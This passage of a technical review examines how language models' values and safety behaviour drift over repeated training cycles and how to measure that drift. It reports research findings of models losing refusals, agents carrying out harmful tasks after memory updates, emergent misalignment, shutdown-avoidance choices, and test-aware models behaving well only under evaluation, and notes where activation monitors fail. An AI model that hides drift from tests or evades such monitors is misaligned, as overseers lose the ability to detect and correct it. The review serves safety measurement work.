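If another cycle of reinforcement learning follows, step 40 is the better starting point, because that model can still solve problems that the step 60 model no longer can. If this is the last cycle and users will see only one answer, step 60 may be the better model to release. The rule based on success in many tries would have stopped this run at step 60, when both checkpoints were already saved.

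The best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck, so the developer should test the chosen checkpoint again on problems that weren't used to choose it. If it doesn't beat the starting checkpoint on those problems, the next cycle should begin from the starting checkpoint, with a changed reward, new data or a lower learning rate.

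## Whether values and safety behaviour change over cycles

When people say that a model's values have drifted, they may mean that it now helps with harmful requests, expresses different opinions, has a different character or pursues different goals. Each of these can change without the others, so a test for one can miss changes in the rest.

| Change | Example | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Lost refusals | The model writes malware that it used to decline to write | Share of harmful requests that it refuses |
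| Changed opinions | It supports a policy on which it used to stay neutral | Stance of its answers to contested questions |
| Changed character | It becomes sarcastic or self-effacing | Comparison of its answers with a description of the trait |
| Changed goals | It tries to avoid being shut down, whatever its task | Choices in imagined scenarios, which are weak evidence |

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) gives an example of character changing while refusals stay the same. Researchers trained models on conversations in which the model played an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. Some models learned to react as if they were worthless, others as if they were worthy. The "worthless" models stated needs of their own less often (by 12.5 to 15.3 points in most comparisons) and were more likely to stop after hearing that an answer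 was wrong. Every group still refused 94% to 100% of harmful requests, so a refusal test would not have detected these changes.

Most of the evidence covers the first three kinds of change. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measures opinions, *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measures refusals and other safety scores, and *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) covers character. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring goals, by asking models to choose between two actions in situations such as an impending shutdown. A model's answers to such questions don't establish what it would work towards over a long task.

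### Supervised fine-tuning sets most opinions

Bhatia and colleagues studied when in training a model's stances on contested topics form. They wrote 50 questions on each of 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, based on prompts from people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities over each topic's questions to measure the model's stance. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

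The study uses two measures. Drift magnitude is the change in one of the three probabilities between the start and end of a stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before that probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

Four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters went through SFT on one of two popular datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations with an OpenAI chatbot, and 72% of its answers on the topics tested are neutral. Alpaca is synthetic, and 67% of its answers are supportive. SFT on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the probability was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. SFT on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets' creators meant them to teach models to follow instructions and did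 not plan their effect on the models' opinions.

Preference training came next, with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a method similar to DPO that needs no reference model. The table shows how much the probability of a supportive answer rose during training on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
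| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal, though the largest, 0.27, exceeds the rise in support for immigration that SFT on Alpaca produced. PPO and SimPO also moved the model from neutral towards supportive on all three topics. Most of the movement came early in the stage, which suggests that it was levelling off, but nobody repeated the stage to see whether a second round would add to it.

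Training on ordinary comparisons changes a model's opinions little because the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in style. To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained on these pairs. When the supporting answer was always preferred, the drift magnitude for support of immigration was 0.53 with DPO, 0.15 with SimPO and zero with PPO. When the opposing answer was preferred, DPO moved the model only partway towards opposition, which did not become its main stance.

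The model changed little under PPO because of the KL penalty, and a weaker penalty allowed more drift. But if a developer replaced the reference model with the latest model every cycle, the penalty would keep the model close only to its most recent opinions.

For DPO, Bhatia and colleagues report that a smaller β led to less drift, the opposite of what the formula for the exact solution predicts. One possible reason is that the size of DPO's updates is proportional to β, so a short run with a small β may stop further from its optimum. Developers would need to test whether raising β keeps a model's opinions from drifting before relying on it.

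Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports a similar pattern in a much larger model. Most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. The result surprised the team, who warn that it may not hold for other model families or future versions of Gemini.

If SFT has the most influence on a model's opinions, each new round of it could change them again. Each of Meta's six training rounds for Llama 3 included SFT on answers that the reward model had picked. A developer using such a schedule could score the stances in each round's SFT data before training on it, as Bhatia and colleagues did with WildChat and Alpaca.

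### Safety scores fall after self-training

Shao and colleagues tested models before and after they trained on tasks they had made themselves. Most of the results come from Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model invents coding problems and solves them, and a program checks the answers. The training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

For the first three tests, the table shows the percentage of responses to harmful requests that a judge model rated safe. For RedCode-Gen, it shows the percentage of requests for malicious code that the tested model refused.

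| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Base, 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Base, 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

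All 14 scores fell. The SALAD-Bench results are the most precise, because that test has more than 21,000 prompts. The steepest falls were in coding, the subject of the training. The smaller Coder model refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious code before self-training and one afterwards. Shao and colleagues also ran the method on two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. The scores trended downwards.

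These models had little safety behaviour to lose. Two of them were base models, and all four gave unsafe responses to about a third of the HarmBench prompts before self-training began. The table therefore shows a weak tendency getting weaker, not the loss of carefully trained refusals. The study also had no comparison run on the same number of coding problems written by people, so any long run of reward for solving coding problems might have had the same effect, whoever wrote them.

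Two other tests started from models that had already been through post-training. A version of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored lower on a test of agent safety after training on planning tasks in generated environments. SEAgent, which operates a computer, learned from a curriculum of tasks based on its recent failures. Its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. On phishing websites, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%, though it fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs. Before the training, the agent refused a user's request to put a frightening picture into a video to scare viewers, but afterwards it complied.

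Shao and colleagues then tried to repair one of the base models with a short stage of safety training. Its HarmBench score, which was 64.0% at the start, rose from 59.5% to 62.75%. They describe the repair as partial, but the remaining shortfall is five of HarmBench's 400 prompts and could be chance. They report no repair of the much larger losses on RedCode-Gen.

### When only an agent's memory or tools change

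An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay the same. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, an agent based on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder summarised strategies from its past coding work over three rounds. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, compared with 99.4% without them. Telling the agent to treat the summaries only as reference material raised the figure to 66.9%.

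In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in seven models whose memories came only from harmless tasks. On one test of web agents, the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. With a prompt of the same length but no memories, the share was 38%, so the content of the memories caused the rise. The memories showed the agent how to finish tasks but gave it no examples of when to decline. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) reports that letting agents build a library of reusable skills increased harm on malicious tasks in 17 of 21 settings. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) found failures that occurred in self-updating agents but not in otherwise identical agents that could not update themselves. Their method searches for such cases, so it doesn't measure how common they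 are.

These results provide little evidence about drift in weights. A developer can reverse this kind of change by deleting the memory, but if the developer uses the agent's logs as training data for the next cycle, the habit can pass into the weights.

### Training one trait moves others

*Side Effects of Character Training* examines how training a model towards one trait affects its other traits. It uses eleven versions of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on its own constitution, a list of 10 to 15 first-person statements describing a trait such as humour, sarcasm or sycophancy. The first stage uses DPO to teach the model to prefer answers that a stronger model wrote in character. The second stage is SFT on the model's own reflections about that character.

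The models then answered moral dilemmas, and all of them acted as judges, along with three leading commercial models. Each judge compared two answers without knowing which models had written them, and picked the one that better fitted a given constitution. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, where a gain of 140 points multiplies a model's underlying score by about 2.2.

Training usually worked as intended, raising the score on the target trait by an average of 156 points. The exception was the goodness constitution, which raised the goodness score by only 15 points. Training on any of the other ten constitutions, including one for being loving, lowered the goodness score. According to the study, the original model was already close to its best on goodness, so almost any change made it worse.

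The most worrying result is that the model trained to be sarcastic gained 140 points on the constitution for misalignment, more than the 115 gained by the model trained to be misaligned. This link between sarcasm and misalignment did not appear when the researchers put the sarcasm constitution in the original model's prompt instead of training on it.

The reliability of the sarcasm result depends on the judges. The scoring method gives more influence to judges that themselves score well on the constitution being tested. For misalignment, this could mean giving the most misaligned models the most influence, as acknowledged in the study. The rest of the pattern doesn't depend on that flaw, but it comes from one small model and one set of dilemmas.

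Each of these models received only one kind of character training, so the study can't show how side effects combine over several cycles. It does track the loving model through its training. Most of the gain in lovingness came during DPO, which also lowered the goodness score. A developer who tested only for lovingness would have seen steady improvement and missed the drop in goodness.

*Context Awareness* adds a second training stage, fine-tuning models with the same eleven characters on data known to cause emergent misalignment. This is when training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. On Qwen 2.5 7B, every character reduced the rate of seriously misaligned answers compared with a model that had no character training. On Llama 3.1 8B, most characters also helped, but sarcasm made the misalignment far worse. An earlier stage can therefore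 change how a model reacts to a later one, and the same earlier stage can have opposite effects on two models of similar size.

### Which dispositions survive later training

Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training text about AI. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more versions, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices and behaved either well or badly. They then tested the models on two sets of questions, each question with two options, one of them misaligned. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set but not the second.

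| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, which included about 176,000 safety examples. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned option on 9% of the covered questions, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its better behaviour therefore persisted through a full round of post-training.

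After post-training, the model trained on text about badly behaved AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a behaviour may make it easier to target in later training. However, they also found that other ways of adding such text left a lasting increase in misalignment. Post-training made the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs slightly worse, perhaps because the safety examples dealt with misuse by people and not with deception or power-seeking by the model.

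This fits only partly with a 2025 study by Ji and others, which Tice and colleagues cite. It found that models resist later training and return to tendencies from pretraining, an effect it calls alignment elasticity. If elasticity were the main influence, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs should have ended up worse than the ordinary one.

The content of later training also matters. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that learned compassion for animals during mid-training. The compassion survived further training on code but faded substantially during training on general helpfulness. Helpfulness training also harmed some kinds of moral reasoning, such as being open about trade-offs, more than coding did. The authors think helpfulness competes with compassion inside the model in a way that coding does not, but they tested only one model and one set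 of mid-training texts, which is too little to establish this.

Coding training left compassion intact in this study, but self-training on code weakened refusals in Shao and colleagues' models, so developers can't call a training stage safe or unsafe in general. The order of stages may also matter. If each cycle ends with helpfulness training, that training could repeatedly weaken a value that developers added during mid-training, and nothing would restore the value until they repeated the mid-training.

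### The argument that losses add up across successors

Some writers on AI alignment worry more about a long chain of successors, each training the next, than about any single change. They imagine an advanced system with many separate motives, including concern for people. When the system trains a successor, it can't pass on every motive exactly, and the motives that guide this training may differ from those that guide its ordinary tasks. Each successor therefore has a slightly different idea of what caring about people means than the system that trained it.

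Building tools and acquiring resources help with almost any task, so every new environment reinforces the motives to do both. Once the systems are too powerful for anyone to correct, nothing reinforces concern for people in the same way. According to this argument, only motives that are repeatedly reinforced will remain after enough generations.

The long-run chance that a value is present depends heavily on how likely it is to return after being lost. Suppose a value has a 5% chance of being lost at each succession and, once lost, a chance c of returning at each later one. The chance that the value is present then settles at c/(c + 0.05).

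| Chance of return, c | Present after 10 successions | After 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 8% | 0% |
| 5% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% | 91% |

These rates are invented, and a real value may weaken or change its meaning instead of vanishing. But the table shows that without restoration, even a small rate of loss eventually eliminates the value. Pessimists therefore need only show that nothing outside the system restores it, while optimists need to show that something does and that it will keep working as the systems grow more capable.

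The research agenda *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, by Quintin Pope and two colleagues, describes how a slight bias could grow over cycles. Suppose a model edits the text its successor will train on, removing anything it considers factually implausible. If it has a slight bias against some group of people, it will remove more of the passages that favour them. The successor learns a stronger bias from what is left, then edits the text for the model after it. The same could happen to a factual belief, an attitude to religion or a style of writing.

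Pope considers this kind of change riskier than changes to a model's architecture, because a model's behaviour comes mostly from its data. He distinguishes first-order values, which concern whether a model satisfies people in a single interaction, from second-order values, which concern whether it continues to do so through many rounds of learning. Current training mostly rewards good behaviour in the moment and does little to encourage stability. Replaying older data may help, but if each model selects which examples to keep, its biases will shape the replayed data.

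A released product has already shown a harmless version of this. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why its models began using goblin metaphors so often. While training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company had unknowingly given high rewards to metaphors involving creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality produced two-thirds of them but only 2.5% of all responses. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as any other response.

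The habit also spread to answers without that personality, although OpenAI had rewarded it only in answers with it. The company explains that a rewarded quirk can appear in outputs that are later used as SFT or preference data, and the next model then learns it. This is amplification across generations of a leading commercial model. However, the habit was a figure of speech, and we can't tell from this evidence whether concern for people would change in the same way.

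### Whether correction and fading prevent the loss

One reply to the pessimists is that developers test every model, train away the faults they find and can go back to an earlier checkpoint, which keeps the chance of return in the calculation above high. The experiments offer some support. A short safety stage brought Shao and colleagues' model back to within five prompts of its original HarmBench score. In Qiu's replay study, distilling from a saved checkpoint restored most of the safety behaviour that later stages had erased. OpenAI found the source of the goblins, retired the personality and removed the faulty reward.

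Someone has to notice a fault before it can be corrected. Mentions of goblins are easy to count and employees found them funny, yet the habit grew across several models before OpenAI traced its cause. OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o because none of its release tests measured sycophancy. A gradual change in how a model understands human welfare would be much harder to notice than either.

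When an unwanted trait comes from SFT, removing every training example that displays it is often surprisingly ineffective, according to Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. The team studied three traits that Gemini already had after SFT alone, which they call hereditary traits: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and a readiness to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. These results weaken the case for correcting traits through data alone, though they don't rule out training directly against a trait.

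Correcting one trait can also worsen another. Training a model to be more loving lowered its goodness score, so a developer who corrects one trait per cycle could partly undo the previous cycle's correction each time.

Another reply is that traits tend to fade on their own. In the seven-trait study of iterated fine-tuning, planted traits rarely grew when each model was trained only to imitate its predecessor. The bad disposition that Tice and colleagues planted in pretraining did not last through post-training.

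But fading is good only if the trait was unwanted. Compassion for animals also faded, as did refusals during self-training. The theory of iterated learning predicts that a chain of imitators returns to whatever its original model already favoured. If developers added concern for people late in training, to a base model that lacked it, fading would remove that concern along with the planted faults. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that developers might guard against this by putting the wanted disposition into pretraining, so that it becomes part of what the model returns to. In their experiments, adding the documents only during the last 10% of base-model training achieved most of the benefit, so a developer wouldn't have to retrain a model from scratch.

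The traits that grew most reliably in the seven-trait study were under constant pressure from preferences, as were the goblins. This makes the reward a better place than imitation alone to look for accumulating drift. Human judges who value being treated well would push models towards concern for people, so repeated preference training could also strengthen that concern. The pessimistic argument holds only if that pressure disappears or rewards only the appearance of concern. None of these experiments tests that possibility, because people designed the reward in all of them.

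### From small models to frontier training

Apart from Google's work on Gemini and the 70-billion-parameter planning model, the experiments that changed weights used models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They also used few cycles. Bhatia and colleagues ran SFT once and preference training once. The self-training runs had no separate cycles, and their downward trend over 200 steps may level off or speed up in a longer schedule.

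Small experiments may overstate how much repeated training weakens refusals. Shao and colleagues' base models began with weak safety behaviour and received no safety examples during self-training. If a company mixed such examples into every stage, as Tice and colleagues did in their SFT and DPO, its models' refusals would probably weaken less. Large developers already go back to repair lost skills, as the GLM-5 and Nemotron recipes show, and they could do the same for refusals.

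Other differences could make frontier training riskier. It uses far more reinforcement learning than these studies and relies more on earlier models to write, grade or filter the data. Commercial models can also pass on habits through public discussion of their behaviour, which small experiments leave out. Tice and colleagues found that ordinary web text about AI made their base models more likely to choose misaligned actions. A widely reported failure could add to that text and influence the next generation, even if the developer resets the weights and discards all the old outputs.

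Experiments on small models are least informative about goals. A 7-billion-parameter model may have no aim that persists across tasks, in which case an experiment can't detect the loss of one. A more capable model might have such an aim and also recognise when it is being tested. Bhatia and colleagues cite evidence that some models behave differently in controlled tests than in open-ended settings. If such a model's refusal rates held steady over ten cycles, its values might have stayed the same, or only its behaviour in tests might have.

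## Measuring drift from cycle to cycle

A test detects drift only if it covers the behaviour that changed and the change is larger than the noise in the scores. Developers should therefore settle most of the measurement before the first cycle, while they still have an untouched model to compare with:

1. List the behaviours to track, write a scoring rule for each and report each score separately.
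2. Write a private test set and keep it away from the training data and from anyone who chooses that data.
3. Save the original model's weights, its settings and the software that ran it.
4. After every cycle, put the same questions to the new checkpoint, its predecessor and the original, using the same server and the same judge.
5. Keep every answer, so that a better judge can score it later.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows why each kind of behaviour should keep its own score. In a preliminary run, he compared two versions of a model on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the score for declining unneeded power and resources fell by about 18 points. An unmodified model's scores could also differ by up to three points between servers.

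The list should cover agent tasks as well as chat. Kaplan cites a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat prompts made a misaligned model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

### Two comparisons for every checkpoint

Suppose an alarm sounds whenever a score falls by at least three points. The table shows two invented schedules, with the change in score from the previous checkpoint and from the original.

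| After cycle | Steady loss | From previous | From original | Rise and fall | From previous | From original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | – | – | 90 | – | – |
| 1 | 94 | −1 | −1 | 92 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | 93 | −1 | −2 | 94 | +2 | +4 |
| 3 | 92 | −1 | −3 | 96 | +2 | +6 |
| 4 | 91 | −1 | −4 | 91 | −5 | +1 |

If the steady loss continues, the model loses ten points over ten cycles. Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one never triggers an alarm, but comparing it with the original triggers one after the third cycle. In the other schedule, the fourth cycle erases most of the earlier gain, but the model still scores above the original, so only the comparison with the previous checkpoint triggers an alarm. The developer also learns from that comparison which cycle to examine.

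Testing the original model again measures total drift much more precisely than adding up the changes between neighbouring checkpoints. If each comparison uses fresh answers, each adds its own random error, and after ten cycles the error of the sum is about 3.2 times that of a single comparison.

### How many answers a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. To meet both conditions, the change must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the comparison. If the two models behave well in shares p₁ and p₂ of their answers, each model must give

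n = 2.8² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers.

| Change to detect | Answers per model |
|---|---|
| 95% to 94% | about 8,150 |
| 95% to 92% | about 1,060 |
| 95% to 90% | about 430 |
| 50% to 45% | about 1,560 |

With 430 answers per model, a developer could reliably detect a loss of one point per cycle only by comparing the fifth checkpoint with the original. Detecting it after a single cycle would take about 19 times as many answers. Rare behaviours also require many answers to track. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, and published rates in open models are often below 1%.

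Answers to rewordings of the same question are not independent. In Kaplan's data, this increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold, so a comparison that would otherwise need 430 answers could need about 1,300. He therefore counts questions, not answers, when he estimates the error. By that standard, a well-known eight-question misalignment test has only eight independent units, however many times the model answers each question.

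Asking both models the same questions lets the developer compare their answers question by question, so the difficulty of the questions largely cancels out.

### Repeated tests and false alarms

A developer who makes two comparisons for each of five behaviours in each of ten cycles runs 100 tests. At the 5% level, these would give about five false alarms on average even if the model never changed. If the developer instead sets the level of each test at 0.05%, the chance of any false alarm across all 100 tests is at most 5%. Telling a rate of 95% from one of 90% then takes about 1,030 answers per model instead of 430.

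This division requires the developer to know the number of cycles in advance. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that spreads a fixed error budget over an open-ended series of attempts. For example, a developer could allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the first cycle and 1.25% in the second, and keep halving it after that. The total never exceeds 5%, but later cycles need more answers to detect the same change.

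False alarms also become more common if a developer checks the result after every batch of answers and stops at the first significant difference. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) proposes a test that allows such checking without raising the false-alarm rate. It compares the distribution of a model's behaviour scores with that of a baseline and includes a tolerance for differences too small to matter. The tolerance is useful because retraining nearly always changes something, and with a large enough sample the test would otherwise flag even a trivial difference.

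A developer can check how often a drift test gives false positives by running it on two sets of answers from the same model. Kaplan did this with 40 combinations of model, training and settings. On the questions about power and resources, 2 of the 40 showed a significant difference, which is the number expected by chance at the 5% level.

### Testing the instrument on known doses

Kaplan wanted to know how much harmful training his test could detect. He fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same 6,000 medical questions each time, and varied only the share of answers that were subtly harmful.

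He then measured self-interest, which means seeking more resources, access or autonomy than a task needs. The test had 30 questions, each worded six ways, and another model classified the answers. Similar questions tested whether the models accepted being stopped or modified, and 35 other prompts tested whether they refused harmful requests.

Qwen's results depended heavily on whether it reasoned before answering. The table shows how many percentage points its share of aligned answers on self-interest changed relative to a version trained only on correct advice. The last column shows power-seeking measured inside the model, as a percentage of the shift at the full dose.

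| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Internal reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

The smallest dose the self-interest test detected was 50% with reasoning off and 90% with reasoning on. The 4.7-point fall at 25% was too small to establish with 30 questions. A narrower test did better at that dose. With reasoning off, the model gave harmful answers to 8% of new medical questions, compared with none after training on correct advice.

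At the 75% dose, the test with reasoning on rules out drift of more than about three points in either direction, yet the same weights score 30 points lower with reasoning off. In another experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift at this dose from 21 points to 5. Kaplan suggests the fine-tuning mainly changed direct answers because its examples contained no reasoning. Reinforcement learning trains the reasoning too, so the reasoning might hide less of the drift, but he did not test this. Developers should run the tests with reasoning on and off.

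The reference model was fine-tuned on correct advice because even harmless fine-tuning changes behaviour. With reasoning off, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell 31 points after training on correct advice, and Llama's fell 19 points. If Kaplan had compared the models trained on harmful answers with the unmodified model, he would have wrongly attributed some of this drop to the harmful answers.

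A developer can use the same control to find the cause of drift in a cycle, by training a second copy without the suspect data. The developer still needs to measure drift against the original model, because the loss of refusals affects users whatever caused it.

Most of the noise came from random variation in the models' answers, and the classifier contributed only 2% to 16%. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than improving the classifier would. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

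The instrument's sensitivity to slow drift is still unknown because each model was fine-tuned only once and most doses had a single training run. Even the 50% dose contains a far larger share of harmful material than a developer would normally let into a cycle.

### SAHOO and its Goal Drift Index

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine several signs of drift into one number, the Goal Drift Index. It compares a model's current answer with its first answer to the same task:

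GDI = 0.38 · meaning + 0.29 · distribution + 0.21 · structure + 0.12 · vocabulary

The meaning term compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. The distribution term measures how far recent embeddings have moved as a group. The structure term covers features such as length and lists, and the vocabulary term compares how often each word occurs. If the four terms were 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5, the index would be 0.39, below the alarm threshold of 0.44.

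Sahoo and colleagues ran the method on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthfulness, for up to 20 cycles each. Besides a high index, a run stops if:

- quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row
- the estimated risk of losing earlier gains passes its own threshold
- an answer breaks every rule set for the task
- the run reaches the maximum number of cycles

The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35 in the three subjects, while quality rose by 18.3% in coding, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness.

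These cycles appear to change only the prompt. In the formulas, each cycle produces a new model, but in the appendix, the feedback goes into an improvement prompt that lists the rules the last answer broke. The appendix describes no weight updates. The results therefore show how a model's answers change as it revises them, not whether training would keep drift below 0.44.

The index also measures how much the output changes, not whether the change is harmful. Changing "these medicines are safe together" to "these medicines are not safe together" reverses the advice but hardly affects vocabulary or structure. Correcting a badly wrong program could register as far more drift.

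The reported numbers need checking as well. *SAHOO* gives the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, and the size of the calibration set as both six and 18 tasks. It has no comparison run without the safeguards. A developer could still measure each cycle's drift from the initial model, but would have to calibrate a new threshold on actual training runs.

### Reading traits from a model's activations

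Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses them to track seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence.

To find the direction for a trait, they give the original model instructions to show the trait or its opposite, followed by ordinary questions. They average the activations in each group, h⁺ and h⁻, and take the difference:

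d = ( h⁺ − h⁻ ) / ‖ h⁺ − h⁻ ‖

At each checkpoint, they run 115 neutral prompts and average the activations again. If h(k) is the average at checkpoint k and h(0) the original average, the drift along the trait is

( h(k) − h(0) ) · d

A separate statistical model, fitted to earlier training runs, predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drift values. The monitor flags a checkpoint if the predicted rate exceeds 6%. On 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (2%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones. A monitor based on training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. The original method missed 37% when it used seven directions unrelated to alignment, such as humour and formality.

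The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Of the 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before misaligned answers crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main benefit is that reading activations at every checkpoint takes less compute than generating and judging answers.

Multi-cycle training would probably make this method less reliable, because a later cycle might start from an already misaligned model. The monitor failed in that situation, and recalibration did not make it reliable. Most of the runs trained a small set of added weights. When Nghiem and colleagues applied the same monitor to training that updated all the weights, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. They did not test reinforcement learning.

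Kaplan's power-seeking reading detected the drift that Qwen's reasoning masked. Testing the answers with reasoning turned off also detected it, and this doesn't require access to the activations.

Harmless training also changes the reading. The shift from training on correct advice was about twice the additional shift from harmful content. On some traits, two training runs on the same data with different random seeds could differ by about 20% of the full shift, so a developer who ran only one control could mistake this variation for drift.

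### Comparing the internals of two checkpoints

Tracking a fixed set of traits can miss changes in other traits. Model diffing avoids choosing traits in advance by looking for any internal feature that differs between two checkpoints. According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the method could reveal behaviour that no existing test covers.

One tool for measuring drift between two models, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary of features from both models' activations. Each feature has one vector for rebuilding the first model's activations and another for the second's. If the vectors have lengths a and b, the ratio a/(a + b) is near 0.5 for a shared feature, near 1 for one that mostly belongs to the first model, and near 0 for one that mostly belongs to the second.

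An ordinary crosscoder tends to miss small changes because its training mostly rewards rebuilding features that both models use often. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) added a term to the training objective for rebuilding the difference between the models, and reserved most of the dictionary for features that changed. The method was tested on ten models that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by planting false beliefs or causing emergent misalignment. It found features linked to the changes, and strengthening or weakening those features altered the behaviour. In each case, though, the researchers already knew how the models had been altered. The method also did no better than a simpler comparison of activations, although the simpler method relied on an AI agent to probe the model.

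The harder task is deciding which differences matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined the features that harmful fine-tuning changed most and found that the majority had no apparent link to alignment. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation grew stronger in every model, while those for refusal and empathy weakened. Even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations to interpret, according to the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal of interpretability research.

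The clearest example from a released model concerns awareness of being tested. Anthropic's report on testing the model, the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, compares internal features during training. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, the model became more aware of evaluations during post-training, and features related to evaluations became active more often. This change can't be detected from a good score on a behavioural test, because a model that recognises the test may behave well for that reason.

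### How the measure can fail

If a developer replaces the judge between cycles, a stricter new judge can lower the scores even when the model has not become worse. Pu and colleagues recommend scoring the same saved checkpoints with both judges. A change in the judge is harder to detect if the judge is a copy of the model in training, because both may come to prefer the same flattering answers.

Kaplan argues that a fixed judge's errors cancel when it scores both models. More precisely, constant errors don't create false drift, but they shrink real drift. If the judge accepts a share s of good answers and a share f of bad ones, it reports

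measured change = ( s − f ) · true change

In a check, Kaplan's classifier for medical advice accepted all the known correct answers but also 23% of the harmful ones, so a 10-point rise in harmful advice would appear as 7.7 points. The error rates may also change as the model does. For example, a judge might at first accept every good answer and 20% of the bad ones. If good answers then fall from 95% to 90% of the total, and the bad ones become persuasive enough that the judge accepts 60% of them, the measured score stays at 96%.

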